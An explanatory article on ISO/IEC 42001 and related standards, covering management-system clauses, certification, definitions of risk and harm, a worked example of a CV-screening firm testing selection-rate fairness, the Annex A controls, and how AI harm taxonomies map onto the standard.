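# ISO/IEC 42001 and related management-system standards as a framework for AI harm and safety

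## What is a management-system standard, and what is ISO/IEC 42001?

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages the artificial intelligence it develops, provides or uses. It came out in December 2023, and an organisation that follows it can pay an outside body to check and certify that it does. It is a management-system standard, which means it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its policies, processes and reviews, whereas a product standard sets requirements for how a product performs.

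A bakery that sells nut-free bread could be held to two kinds of standard. A product standard would limit the milligrams of nut protein per kilogram of bread and give a laboratory method for measuring it, so any suitable laboratory could check a loaf. A management-system standard would require the owner to adopt a policy on allergens, work out how nuts might get into the dough, make someone responsible for keeping them out, keep records and fix whatever goes wrong. An auditor would read the records and question the staff, but might never test a loaf. A bakery could do all of this properly and still sell a loaf with nuts in it, and a careless bakery could go years without selling one.

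Under the drafting rules in ISO/IEC (2021), a management-system standard "shall not include directly related product or service specifications", nor may it include test methods or performance levels. So ISO/IEC 42001 contains no maximum error rate for face recognition and no list of requests that a chatbot must refuse. The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), requires an organisation to monitor and measure, and its definition of performance covers the results of AI systems as well as the results of managing them, but the organisation picks the thresholds. Its definition of a control (a measure meant to maintain or change a risk, such as a test or an approval step) includes a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

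Whether ISO/IEC 42001 makes AI safer is therefore three questions: whether a process exists, whether the AI system performs safely, and whether fewer people are harmed. An audit against the standard directly addresses the first. The second requires testing the system, and the third requires counting the people harmed.

### The shared clauses and the plan-do-check-act cycle

ISO/IEC 42001 looks much like its older relatives, and deliberately so. ISO 9001 covers quality, ISO 14001 the environment, ISO/IEC 27001 information security and ISO 45001 health and safety at work. Their common template, which ISO and IEC call the harmonised structure, fixes the clause numbers, the clause titles, a core of identical text and a set of basic definitions. Clauses 1 to 3 hold the preliminaries. The requirements sit in the other seven:

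- **Clause 4, context:** the organisation works out its situation, who has a stake in what it does, and which of its activities the system will cover.
- **Clause 5, leadership:** top managers adopt a policy and hand out responsibilities.
- **Clause 6, planning:** the organisation assesses risks, chooses what to do about them and sets objectives.
- **Clause 7, support:** it provides money, skills, communication and documents.
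- **Clause 8, operation:** it carries out the plans.
- **Clause 9, performance evaluation:** it monitors, audits itself and reports to management.
- **Clause 10, improvement:** it corrects failures and their causes.

The common text includes requirements that have nothing to do with AI in particular. For example, Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for it. ISO has issued a climate amendment to the workplace-safety standard too.

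Because ISO management-system standards share common text, a company that already holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can run one integrated system for both standards and combine the audits. But the shared text also has to suit cocoa growers and electoral offices, which have management-system standards of their own, so the AI-specific content is in the material added for ISO/IEC 42001. This is mainly an AI risk assessment, an AI system impact assessment (a documented look at the effects on individuals, groups and societies) and an annex of reference controls.

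The clauses follow a cycle. The catalogue entry for the standard, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), names it as plan-do-check-act. In the bakery it might go like this:

1. **Plan (clause 6).** The owner decides that no nuts may reach the plain loaves, sees that the shared mixer is the likeliest route, and budgets for another one.
2. **Do (clauses 7 and 8).** The staff learn the new routine, keep the mixers apart and log each cleaning.
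3. **Check (clause 9).** After three months the owner reads the logs, sends some loaves to a laboratory and learns that Monday's batches contain traces of nut.
4. **Act (clause 10).** The weekend cleaner turns out to use one cloth for both mixers. The owner changes the routine, and the next round of planning starts from there.

This is a sensible way to run a bakery, but the owner sets how strict it is. If the owner had decided in step 1 that a few traces were fine, the same cycle would have worked just as smoothly, with the same neat logs, and Monday's loaves would have stayed on the shelf.

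### Who wrote it, and whom it covers

ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission. The members of both are national standards bodies, which send experts to technical committees. The two organisations run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1. Its subcommittee for artificial intelligence, SC 42, wrote ISO/IEC 42001. The first edition appeared on 18 December 2023 and has 51 pages. ISO describes it as the world's first AI management system standard.

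ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation, "regardless of size, type and nature", that provides or uses products or services that rely on AI systems. An organisation can be anything from a sole trader to a public authority, so the standard can apply to a laboratory that trains large models or a dentist who uses an AI program to book appointments. Each organisation must determine its own role, such as developer, provider, tester or user, and the role affects which requirements apply and to what extent. Adoption is voluntary, and the introduction describes it as "a strategic decision for an organization".

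According to its scope, ISO/IEC 42001 is intended to help an organisation develop, provide or use AI systems "responsibly in pursuing its objectives", and meet the requirements that apply to it and its obligations to interested parties. The objectives are the organisation's own, and the standard's list of definitions does not include "responsibly".

"Scope" also means the activities, products and units that a particular management system covers, and this meaning matters more in practice. The organisation sets this scope itself, after considering its situation and what its interested parties require, and must document it. If the scope covers only part of a larger company, then under ISO/IEC 42001 that part counts as "the organization" and the people who run it count as "top management". A firm with forty AI products could put one product team in scope, and the head of that team could then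 meet all the leadership requirements in clause 5.

### Conformity, certification, accreditation and the law

These words have different meanings. **Conformity** is the fulfilment of a requirement, and a nonconformity is a failure to fulfil one. An organisation can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without telling anyone.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that auditors work from, treats **certification** as a third party's formal statement that someone has shown they meet the requirements. A third party is a body that is independent of the provider of the thing being assessed and has no interest in it as a user. When a company issues such a statement about itself, the statement is called a "declaration".

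**Accreditation** is the level above certification, where an accreditation body vouches for the certifier. The official definition, reproduced in Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, refers to a formal demonstration of "competence, impartiality and consistent operation". Companies that call their AI management system "accredited" have usually confused accreditation with certification.

**Legal compliance** means obeying applicable law, and a certificate does not establish it. According to ISO/IEC, the assurance in a statement of conformity does not by itself provide "contractual or other legal guarantees". The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards also states that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 are not aligned with the quality management system that the EU's AI Act requires.

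Only some standards can lead to a certificate at all. ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* separates management-system standards that contain requirements (Type A) from those that contain only guidance (Type B), and certification is possible only against requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 is Type A. Its companions, which readers will often see cited beside it, do other jobs:

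| Document | Purpose | Can an organisation have its AI management system certified against it? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Terms and concepts for AI | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing AI risk | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance on assessing the impact of an AI system | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems | No; it serves to accredit the certifiers |

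Of these, ISO/IEC 22989 is special because ISO/IEC 42001 adopts its definitions as binding. Under ISO's rule, no one can be certified to ISO/IEC 23894, so a vendor that advertised such certification would be making a false claim.

### Harm, incidents and two meanings of risk

Most of product safety's settled vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which is written for people who draft safety standards. **Harm** is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A **hazard** is a potential source of harm. Suppose a hospital uses an AI program to rank emergency patients by urgency, and the program tends to underrate chest pain. That tendency is a hazard, and it leads to harm when a patient goes home with an untreated heart attack.

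This notion of harm is too narrow for AI. A program that rejects job applicants because of their race injures no one's health and damages no property. In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, proposed a wider definition. An **AI incident** is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. beSpacific reprints the four kinds of harm that count: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. This definition would cover the harm to the rejected applicants. The word "hazard" can mislead, because *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's explanation of its terms, defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could have led to harm,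 similar to a near miss, whereas Guide 51 defines a hazard as the source of the danger. Incident databases also differ on whether to count near misses.

The disagreement about **risk** is more fundamental. Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on how many people are exposed to the hazard, how often the dangerous event occurs, and whether anyone can still avert or limit the harm. In an example with invented numbers, the hospital sees 10,000 emergency patients a year, 200 of whom are having a heart attack. The program underrates ten of those 200, and nurses catch eight of the errors. The risk, in Guide 51's sense, is that two patients a year are wrongly sent home and some of them may die, so it cannot be stated without mentioning the patients.

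ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", where an effect is any deviation from what was expected, good or bad. The hospital's list of risks can therefore include a budget overrun, a lawsuit, bad press, a queue that shrinks faster than planned, and the two misjudged patients in 10,000. The risk assessment has to identify the risks that help or hinder the hospital's own AI objectives. If the main objective is shorter waiting times, the two patients could rank fairly low on the list.

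The standard has safeguards against this. The risk assessment must consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the organisation, and a separate impact assessment concentrates on individuals and societies. A note also lets an organisation adopt the Guide 51 definition if that suits its sector. A conscientious hospital would end up with the two patients at the top of its list. But an organisation can conform without using the note. ISO/IEC drafting rules allow a committee to add a narrower definition of risk for its own field, but SC 42 kept the general one.

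For someone who could be hurt, the definition matters less than who decides how much risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on "the current values of society". Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and managers it designates approve whatever risk remains, even when other people bear it, such as patients whose heart attacks could be missed.

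European officials have made much the same objection. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, finds "fundamental differences" between managing risks to an organisation's objectives and addressing the risks that AI systems pose to individuals, and says standards for the AI Act should do the latter. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, the draft European standard on AI risk covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but it specifies no acceptable level, so providers still choose the limit.

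## What must a developer do to conform to ISO/IEC 42001?

A developer conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 by meeting the requirements in clauses 4 to 10, most of which result in a document. In ISO's drafting style, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a reader can find the obligations by searching for "shall". ISO notes that an organisation does not have to carry out the clauses in the order they appear. This section describes the impact assessment before risk treatment because the results of the impact assessment feed into the risk assessment.

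The running example and its numbers are invented. A firm of forty people sells a program that reads job applications and picks CVs for a recruiter to look at. A group's selection rate is the share of its CVs that the program picks. Before testing, the firm decides that the lower of two groups' selection rates must be at least 0.80 times the higher one. If the program picks 30% of men's CVs, it must pick at least 24% of women's.

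### Role, scope and policy

Clause 4 requires the firm to determine its roles. ISO lists six kinds in a note: providers, producers, customers, partners, subjects and relevant authorities. The firm is a producer because it builds the program, a provider because it sells the program, and a customer because the program runs on a language model rented from another company. Job applicants are "AI subjects", who have no contract with the firm and most of whom will never hear of it.

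The firm must then determine who its interested parties are, what they require, and which of those requirements it will address. This gives it a lot of discretion. For example, applicants would presumably like to know why the program passed them over, but the firm could note this and decide not to address it.

The main record for clause 4 is the scope statement. Our firm includes the CV-screening product in its scope and leaves out an older tool for scheduling interviews. ISO/IEC 42001 does not expressly require a written list of interested parties, but without one the firm would struggle to show an auditor that it had identified them.

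Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy. The policy must suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for setting objectives, and include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. It does not have to mention safety or fairness, though our firm's policy promises applicants of either sex "a fair chance of reaching a recruiter". Top management must also put someone in charge of conformity and of reporting on how the management system performs, so an auditor would ask for the policy and for evidence of who is responsible for what.

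The firm then sets objectives based on the policy (clause 6.2), which must be measurable "if practicable". It writes down two objectives, to halve the time recruiters spend reading CVs and to keep every release at or above the 0.80 ratio. For each one, it must also plan who will do what, by when and with what resources, and how it will evaluate the result.

Clause 7, on support, requires the firm to provide resources, make sure people are competent and know the policy, and decide what to communicate to whom. The auditor would want evidence of competence, such as the training record of the data scientist who runs the fairness test.

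### Risk criteria and the risk assessment

Clause 6.1.1 requires the firm to set risk criteria that help it tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The clause gives no number and no method for choosing one, so the firm chose 0.80 itself and could equally have chosen 0.90 or 0.65. The best-known American framework, the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also leaves this choice to the organisation. NIST has published a crosswalk, a table that links the framework's entries to those in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It pairs clause 6.1.1 with a provision that organisations determine and document their own risk tolerances.

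An auditor would ask to see the criteria in writing. The clause itself only requires records of what the firm did to identify and address risks and opportunities, but the firm has to compare the findings of its risk assessment with the criteria, which is hard to do if nobody wrote them down. Clause 7.5 requires documents to be suitably identified, such as with a date and an author, and to be reviewed and approved. The date matters because a pass mark has little value if the firm set it after seeing the test result.

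The risk assessment itself (clause 6.1.2) has to do the following:

- identify the risks that help or hinder the firm's AI objectives
- assess what each would mean for the firm, for individuals and for societies
- assess how likely each is, where that applies, and give it a level
- compare the levels with the criteria and decide which risks to treat first

Repeated assessments must also be able to give consistent, valid and comparable results. So the firm fixes a test set of 20,000 old applications, half from women and half from men, with similar qualifications. (How to test properly is a subject of its own.) The program picks 2,100 of the women's CVs and 3,000 of the men's:

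21% ÷ 30% = 0.70

This is below 0.80, so by the firm's criteria the risk is unacceptable. To pass, the program would have had to pick another 300 women.

The firm enters the risk in its register. The consequences are lawsuits and lost clients for the firm, lost interviews for the applicants, and possibly greater inequality in employment for society if many employers buy the program. The firm doesn't need to estimate the likelihood, because the test has already shown the gap. The auditor would ask for a description of the assessment process and, under clause 8.2, the results of every risk assessment the firm has carried out.

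As with the hospital and its waiting times, what counts as a risk depends on the firm's objectives. If the firm had written down only its objective about recruiters' time, a skewed selection rate would not obviously have been a risk. This is one reason the standard requires another assessment.

### The impact assessment

The impact assessment (clause 6.1.4) starts from the people an AI system affects. The firm must determine what the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to them, given the technical and social setting and the jurisdictions where the system runs. The risk assessment also considers consequences for individuals and societies, but it starts from the firm's objectives and ends with a comparison against the firm's criteria. Clause 6.1.4 sets no threshold for acceptable impact, but the firm must document the result of the impact assessment and consider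 it in the risk assessment.

A server failure that drove away the firm's biggest client would rank high in the risk assessment but barely appear in the impact assessment. The reverse could be true if a client set the program to reject applicants automatically, with no recruiter reading the rejected applications. The client would be happy and the firm would get paid, but if the program underrated an applicant, no recruiter would catch the mistake.

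The impact assessment clause applies regardless of a system's potential impact, so a firm cannot skip the assessment simply because it regards its product as harmless. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes the assessment more narrowly, as a requirement for systems with a high potential impact.

Clause 6.1.4 is short, and in May 2025 ISO and IEC published a separate guide to the assessment, ISO/IEC 42005. The published edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), devotes one clause to the process and another to what an organisation should write down. The final draft of January 2025, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), spells out the earlier steps. With our firm filled in, the process goes roughly like this:

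1. The organisation documents its process and links it to its other processes, such as the risk assessment and any privacy assessment. The firm borrows the template in the guide's Annex E.
2. It decides when to assess. ISO (2025) recommends doing so throughout the system's life, from design to monitoring after release. Reasons to reassess include a new use, new kinds of users, different data, changed performance and new laws, and the reassessment should come before the organisation makes the change. The firm will reassess before each retraining and before it enters a new country.
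3. It sets the scope, which can be the whole system or a component. The firm includes the rented language model.
4. It assigns responsibilities, including for contact with people who can contribute. The draft's examples run from marketing and legal staff to labour representatives. The firm's product manager talks to two recruiters and a trade union official.
5. It sets thresholds for "sensitive" uses, which can do people significant harm, and "restricted" uses, which laws, policies or contracts limit. CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's summary, adds that such cases need a route for escalation and approval. The firm classes all hiring as sensitive, so its chief executive has to approve the assessment.
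6. It performs the assessment, analyses the results, records and reports them, and obtains approval.
7. It monitors and reviews the assessment afterwards.

The draft also lets an organisation that makes many AI systems run a short version of the assessment first and keep the full one for "high-risk" systems, provided it documents what it means by high-risk. This is sensible for a company with two hundred small tools, but it leaves another threshold for the company to set itself.

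The written assessment should cover the system and its purpose, the data, the algorithms and models, the place and languages of deployment, the people affected, the benefits and harms, possible failures and misuse, and the measures the organisation will take. For our firm, the useful section is the one on people affected. The firm's clients receive about 500,000 applications from women a year. With a selection rate of 21% instead of 30%, about 45,000 fewer of those applications reach a recruiter. The recruiters also say that two clients already use the program to reject people automatically, which the firm's manual advises against and the guide calls reasonably foreseeable misuse.

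An auditor would ask for the documented process and the results of all the impact assessments. ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, so a firm can ignore it and still conform to ISO/IEC 42001. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 also defines an impact assessment slightly less strictly, since the organisation has only to consider the impacts, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 it identifies, evaluates and addresses them.

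### Risk treatment and the statement of applicability

The firm now has a risk that its own rules don't allow it to accept, and clause 6.1.3 requires it to choose a response. The clause doesn't list the options, but NIST's framework lists four: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk. The firm could avoid the risk by withdrawing the program, but it decides to mitigate it.

The developer must then determine all the controls it needs and compare them with the reference list in Annex A to check that it has not left out a necessary one. I suspect that many firms start with the annex instead, which reverses the procedure.

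The outcome is the statement of applicability, the document in which an organisation lists its controls and justifies including or excluding each. This is probably the record that an auditor will use most. Acceptable grounds for exclusion include that the risk assessment shows no need for a control, or that no outside rule requires it. An organisation can exclude a control for all its AI systems or only for some, and it can add controls of its own or take them from elsewhere. Part of the firm's statement might look like this:

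| Control | Status | The firm's justification |
|---|---|---|
| AI system verification and validation (A.6.2.4) | Included | The selection-rate test needs a written method and a pass mark |
| Quality of data for AI systems (A.7.4) | Included | The training data contain past hiring decisions that favoured men |
| External reporting (A.8.3) | Included | Applicants and clients need a way to report unfair results |
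| Suppliers (A.10.3) | Included | The program runs on a rented language model |
| The three controls on use (A.9.2 to A.9.4) | Excluded | Clients run the program; the firm does not use it |
| Release gate | Added by the firm | Someone other than the developer must sign the test result before release |

An auditor would probably start with the excluded controls. If the firm's own personnel department has begun using the program to screen applicants, the justification for leaving out A.9 is false. A firm can exclude only controls, so one that dropped all four controls on impact assessment would still have to carry out the assessment, because clause 6.1.4 requires it.

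The firm must also write a treatment plan, and its designated managers must approve both the plan and any remaining risk. The auditor would ask for the plan, the approvals and a description of the treatment process.

### The 38 controls of Annex A

Annex A groups its 38 controls under nine headings, numbered A.2 to A.10. Summaries often mention nine objectives, as Dhiman does, but ISO prints ten, because the heading on the AI system life cycle has two. The control names below follow the standard's own text:

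| Heading | Objective, in short | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies related to AI | Direction and support from management | AI policy; alignment with other organizational policies; review of the AI policy |
| A.3 Internal organization | Accountability inside the organisation | AI roles and responsibilities; reporting of concerns |
| A.4 Resources for AI systems | Knowing what the system is made of, so as to understand its risks | Resource documentation; data resources; tooling resources; system and computing resources; human resources |
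| A.5 Assessing impacts of AI systems | Assessing effects on people and societies | AI system impact assessment process; documentation of AI system impact assessments; assessing AI system impact on individuals or groups of individuals; assessing societal impacts of AI systems |
| A.6 AI system life cycle | Responsible development (A.6.1), and criteria for each stage of the system's life (A.6.2) | A.6.1: objectives for responsible development of AI system; processes for responsible AI system design and development. A.6.2: AI system requirements and specification; documentation of AI system design and development; AI system verification and validation; AI system deployment; AI system operation and monitoring; AI system technical documentation; AI system recording of event logs |
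| A.7 Data for AI systems | Understanding what the data do to the system | Data for development and enhancement of AI system; acquisition of data; quality of data for AI systems; data provenance; data preparation |
| A.8 Information for interested parties of AI systems | Giving people what they need to judge the risks | System documentation and information for users; external reporting; communication of incidents; information for interested parties |
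| A.9 Use of AI systems | Responsible use, in line with the organisation's policies | Processes for responsible use of AI systems; objectives for responsible use of AI system; intended use of the AI system |
| A.10 Third-party and customer relationships | Clear responsibilities when others are involved | Allocating responsibilities; suppliers; customers |

Under each heading the numbering starts at 2, so "AI policy" is A.2.2 and "Suppliers" is A.10.3.

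Twenty-five of the 38 controls require the organisation to document something. The control on verification and validation, for instance, requires it to define and document its measures and specify criteria for using them. A few controls affect the product more directly. The organisation must ensure that its data meet its own quality requirements (A.7.4) and that a system meets "appropriate requirements" before deployment (A.6.2.5), and it must give outsiders a way to report adverse impacts (A.8.3). But the organisation decides what the quality requirements are and which requirements are appropriate.

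Anyone who drafts a statement of applicability should work from the standard itself, because several online lists give the wrong names for its controls. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* labels A.2.3 "AI roles and responsibilities", but that control concerns alignment with other policies. It also lists A.4.5 as a control on continuity and resilience, but A.4.5 covers system and computing resources. A firm that relied on this list could believe it had a control for keeping its program running in an outage, when the standard required only a record of the hardware it uses. The compliance vendor Hicomply (2025) calls A.2 "AI Risk Management", although A.2 is about policies. NIST's crosswalk also has a few errors, including a row that labels the guidance on AI policy "Customers". The headings in AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which links the standard to a Singaporean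 testing framework, do match the original.

Of the standard's four annexes, A and B are normative, meaning they form part of its requirements, while C and D are informative and not binding. Even the normative annexes leave organisations some discretion. Annex A states that organisations need not use all its controls. They must consider Annex B's guidance on implementing each control, but they may modify it or substitute their own approach without justifying this in the statement of applicability.

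Annex C suggests eleven objectives, such as fairness, safety and robustness. It also lists seven sources of risk, such as the level of automation and poor training data. Annex D explains how to combine the AI management system with standards for other areas, such as information security, privacy, food safety and medical devices.

### Treatment, retest and review

The firm first tries stripping names, photographs and pronouns from the CVs before the program reads them. On the retest, the program picks 2,200 of the 10,000 women and again 3,000 of the men, a ratio of 0.73. Career breaks and part-time jobs still set many women's CVs apart. The standard warns that controls "may not always exert" their intended effect, and Clause 8.3 requires the firm to verify that its treatment works and, if it does not, to review it and update the plan.

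For its second attempt, the firm removes the hiring decisions of three clients that had employed very few women, retrains the program and stops it from marking applicants down for career breaks. The program now picks 2,500 women and 3,000 men, so the ratio is 0.83 and the program passes. An auditor would expect to see both retests, because the firm must keep the results of all its risk treatments, including the one that failed.

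The risk is smaller but remains. The program passes 25% of women's applications to a recruiter, compared with 30% of men's, which means about 25,000 fewer women's applications get through each year than if it treated both groups alike. The designated manager has to accept this residual risk on the firm's behalf, in a dated approval with their name on it.

Once the program is on sale, clause 8.1 requires the firm to run its processes as planned, monitor whether its controls work, manage changes, and control relevant products and services it gets from outside suppliers. For example, when the supplier updates the rented language model, the firm should check whether the ratio has changed. The auditor would ask for enough records, such as release approvals and change logs, to be confident that the firm followed its plans.

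Clause 9.1 requires monitoring and measurement, but the firm decides what to monitor, how and when. Monitoring is harder than testing here because many clients do not record applicants' sex or will not share it, so the firm arranges for four large clients to send it counts every quarter. It could have chosen to monitor only crashes and response times, but then nobody would notice if the ratio fell from 0.83 to 0.75. The results serve as the record, and the control on event logs requires the firm to keep logs at least while the program is in use.

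The firm must also audit itself at planned intervals (clause 9.2). Its auditors must be objective and impartial, and they check whether the management system meets both the standard's requirements and the firm's own, and whether it works in practice. A colleague from the finance team does the audit and finds that one version went out without a fairness test because its developer considered it a minor update. The external auditor would ask to see the audit programme and this finding.

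The missed test is a nonconformity, so clause 10.2 applies. The firm has to correct the problem and deal with its consequences, look for the cause, check whether the same thing has happened elsewhere, take action, and later review whether the action worked. The firm tests the version, and the result is 0.81. It then finds that the release procedure exempted minor updates without defining them, and deletes the exemption. The firm has to record what went wrong, what it did and what the results were.

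Finally, top management reviews the whole system (clause 9.3). It must consider earlier decisions, changes in circumstances and in what interested parties expect, and trends in nonconformities, measurements and audit results. The directors decide to extend the fairness test to age groups, and the minutes serve as the record.

### What if the firm had chosen 0.65?

If the firm had set the threshold at 0.65 in its criteria and objectives from the start, the same program, with the same figures of 21% and 30%, would have passed at 0.70 without retraining. It would have gone on sale with the full gap of 45,000 applications a year, and the risk register, statement of applicability and test report could all have been in order.

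Several requirements might still rule out such a lax criterion, and the strongest are those concerning the law. Clause 4.1 requires the firm to determine the external issues that affect its management system, and a note lists applicable legal requirements among them. The firm's policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and its objectives must take them into account. If a statute or a client's contract requires a ratio of 0.80, the firm cannot sensibly defend 0.65. But that limit comes from the statute or the contract, so a firm that sells where neither exists has no such limit. Dhiman makes the more general point that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable or high risk to context, contract or law.

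The firm's own policy is another obstacle, because the risk assessment has to be consistent with it. In the policy, the firm promises applicants "a fair chance of reaching a recruiter", and an internal auditor could reasonably ask how 0.65 fits that promise. The firm could reply that it considers 0.65 fair, or it could remove the promise from the policy.

The impact assessment would record the 45,000 applications, and the firm would have to consider that figure in its risk assessment. A conscientious manager who read it would probably raise the criterion, but the firm can record that it has considered the figure and leave the criterion unchanged. Similarly, a particular manager must sign off on the residual risk. That may well make the manager think harder about the decision, but they work for the firm and may have a sales target.

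Annex B comes closest to a test of the criterion itself. Under its guidance on monitoring, an organisation should consider what values are acceptable for each metric, based on, for example, experts' recommendations and interested parties' expectations relative to existing practice without AI. The firm would then need to ask how recruiters did before they had the program. If they had picked women at 0.90 times the men's rate, a ratio of 0.65 would look indefensible. The guidance on impact assessment lists fairness among the areas to consider and advises consulting experts where necessary. An auditor could press the firm hard on these points, but the firm only has to consider the guidance, not follow it.

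After release, the remaining checks mostly measure the firm against the criterion it set for itself. The internal audit would correctly find that the program meets the 0.65 criterion. Clause 8.1 calls for the firm to consider corrective action if its controls miss their intended results, and they have not. The management review has a wider scope because directors must consider changes in what interested parties need and expect, so a run of complaints could lead them to raise the criterion.

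Complaints would have to come through the channel for external reporting, which suits some harms better than others. An applicant who receives someone else's rejection letter knows something has gone wrong and can report it, but one whom the program passes over because of a career break knows only that she did not get an interview. She cannot calculate a selection rate from one application. The firm's clients could calculate one, but they may not have done so.

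## How are lists of AI harms mapped onto the standard?

A harm taxonomy is an organised list of the kinds of harm or risk that AI systems can cause, such as discrimination or leaked personal data. Dozens of published taxonomies include the kind of harm done to a woman who loses a chance of a job because the screening program passes over her CV due to a career break. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 does not name this harm, because its entries are things an organisation should do, such as document its data resources. None of its 38 control names contains the word "bias", "privacy", "safety" or "security".

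The standard requires an impact assessment but doesn't list the impacts to look for, so a firm needs some way to connect it to a list of harms. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) note this gap in the A.5 controls and conclude that evaluators need a vocabulary from elsewhere. Without one, our forty-person firm will assess whatever harms its staff happen to think of. They would probably think of discrimination against women, but might well forget the applicant whose CV has a gap because he spent a year in hospital.

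### What the lists contain

Galdon Clavell and colleagues count at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk. The most comprehensive recent collection, the MIT AI Risk Repository, draws more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and classifies them by cause and by domain. The causal classification records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether this was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The domain classification has seven areas of harm, divided into subdomains. The harm from our firm's program would be classified under discrimination, as harm an AI system caused unintentionally after deployment.

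AIR 2024 (short for AI Risk Categorization) is a four-level list of 314 types of risk taken from eight government policies and sixteen company policies. An entry is easy to trace back to a rule, but a harm that no government or company has written about will be missing. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which uses the list to sort news stories, describes its perspective as "global, yet limited".

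NIST AI 600-1, the American standards institute's profile for generative AI, has only twelve risk areas. Four concern what a model produces: violent or hateful material, obscene material, confident falsehoods, and damage to the quality of public information. The other eight are weapons information, privacy, security, harmful bias, intellectual property, environmental damage, the way people and AI systems work together, and components from suppliers. The profile suggests actions for each area, which makes it more practical than most such lists.

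The AI Harm Framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classifies incidents by whether the harm is tangible, such as an injury, or intangible, such as discrimination, and by whether it has occurred or might occur. A case must also have someone who suffered the harm and a direct link to an AI system. That link would be hard to establish for CV screening.

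A firm that says it has "mapped all the harms" could therefore have mapped twelve entries or 1,700. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) argues that the existing lists reflect their creators' goals and biases, use inconsistent terms and are not maintained. It also quotes the UN's AI advisory board, which called a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand". The firm still has to pick a list, and it should record which one and which version.

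Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 lists objectives and sources of risk rather than harms. *Understanding the Scope and Purpose of ISO 42001 Annex C*, a guide from the compliance vendor ISMS.online, includes accountability and AI expertise among the objectives, and complex environments and technology readiness among the sources. Some objectives have a harm as their opposite, as fairness does in unfairness, but they don't specify who is harmed or how. The opposite of AI expertise is a lack of expertise, which is a cause of harm rather than a harm itself.

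ISO/IEC 42005, the guide to impact assessment, comes closer. Its own Annex C, "Harms and benefits taxonomy", takes up two of the document's 39 pages, according to the ISO/IEC contents list. According to CMS, the annex provides a template for working through harms and benefits under objectives such as fairness, reliability, privacy and environmental impact. BSI's catalogue entry for the British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), adds safety and consistency to these objectives. Under fairness, our firm might enter the lost interviews as a harm and, as a benefit, that the program checks the five-hundredth CV as thoroughly as the first.

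*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) notes that no agreed taxonomy of AI benefits exists. The column for benefits is therefore useful, but the firm has to supply most of the detail itself.

### From a harm to a control

The following procedure puts together the practice of Galdon Clavell and colleagues with that of other crosswalks:

1. **Separate the harm, the mechanism and the cause.** The harm is what people lose, the mechanism is the behaviour through which they lose it, and the cause is whatever produced that behaviour. In our example, women lose chances of an interview (harm) because the program marks CVs down for career breaks (mechanism), which it learned from the decisions of clients that had hired few women (cause).
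2. **Find the controls that bear on each.** Impact assessment deals with the harm, testing and monitoring can detect the mechanism, and the data controls deal with the cause.
3. **Grade each match.** The usual grades are exact, close, broad, narrow and related.
4. **Record the gaps.** If no control bears on part of the problem, the table should have an entry saying so.

Much of the difficulty lies in step 1. Galdon Clavell and colleagues object that catalogues list a mechanism ("dataset bias") beside a harm ("discriminatory outcomes") and a cause ("lack of team diversity"). A firm that copied all three into its risk register would record one problem as three risks, and might count one of them as resolved after hiring a more diverse team. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a study of real incidents, avoids this by using separate codebooks for harms, failure modes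 and the people affected.

The boundaries are not always clear. Dataset bias could just as well be a cause, as it is in our example. Galdon Clavell and colleagues treat unequal allocation of opportunities and unequal quality of service as mechanisms, but *Toward Valid Measurement* reports a scheme that counts both among five basic harms of predictive AI, along with stereotyping, denigration and problems of representation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the standards' own vocabulary of hazard, event and consequence, and concedes that separating a hazard from other sources of risk involves "some subjectivity". The choice of scheme probably matters little, provided a firm uses the same one in every row.

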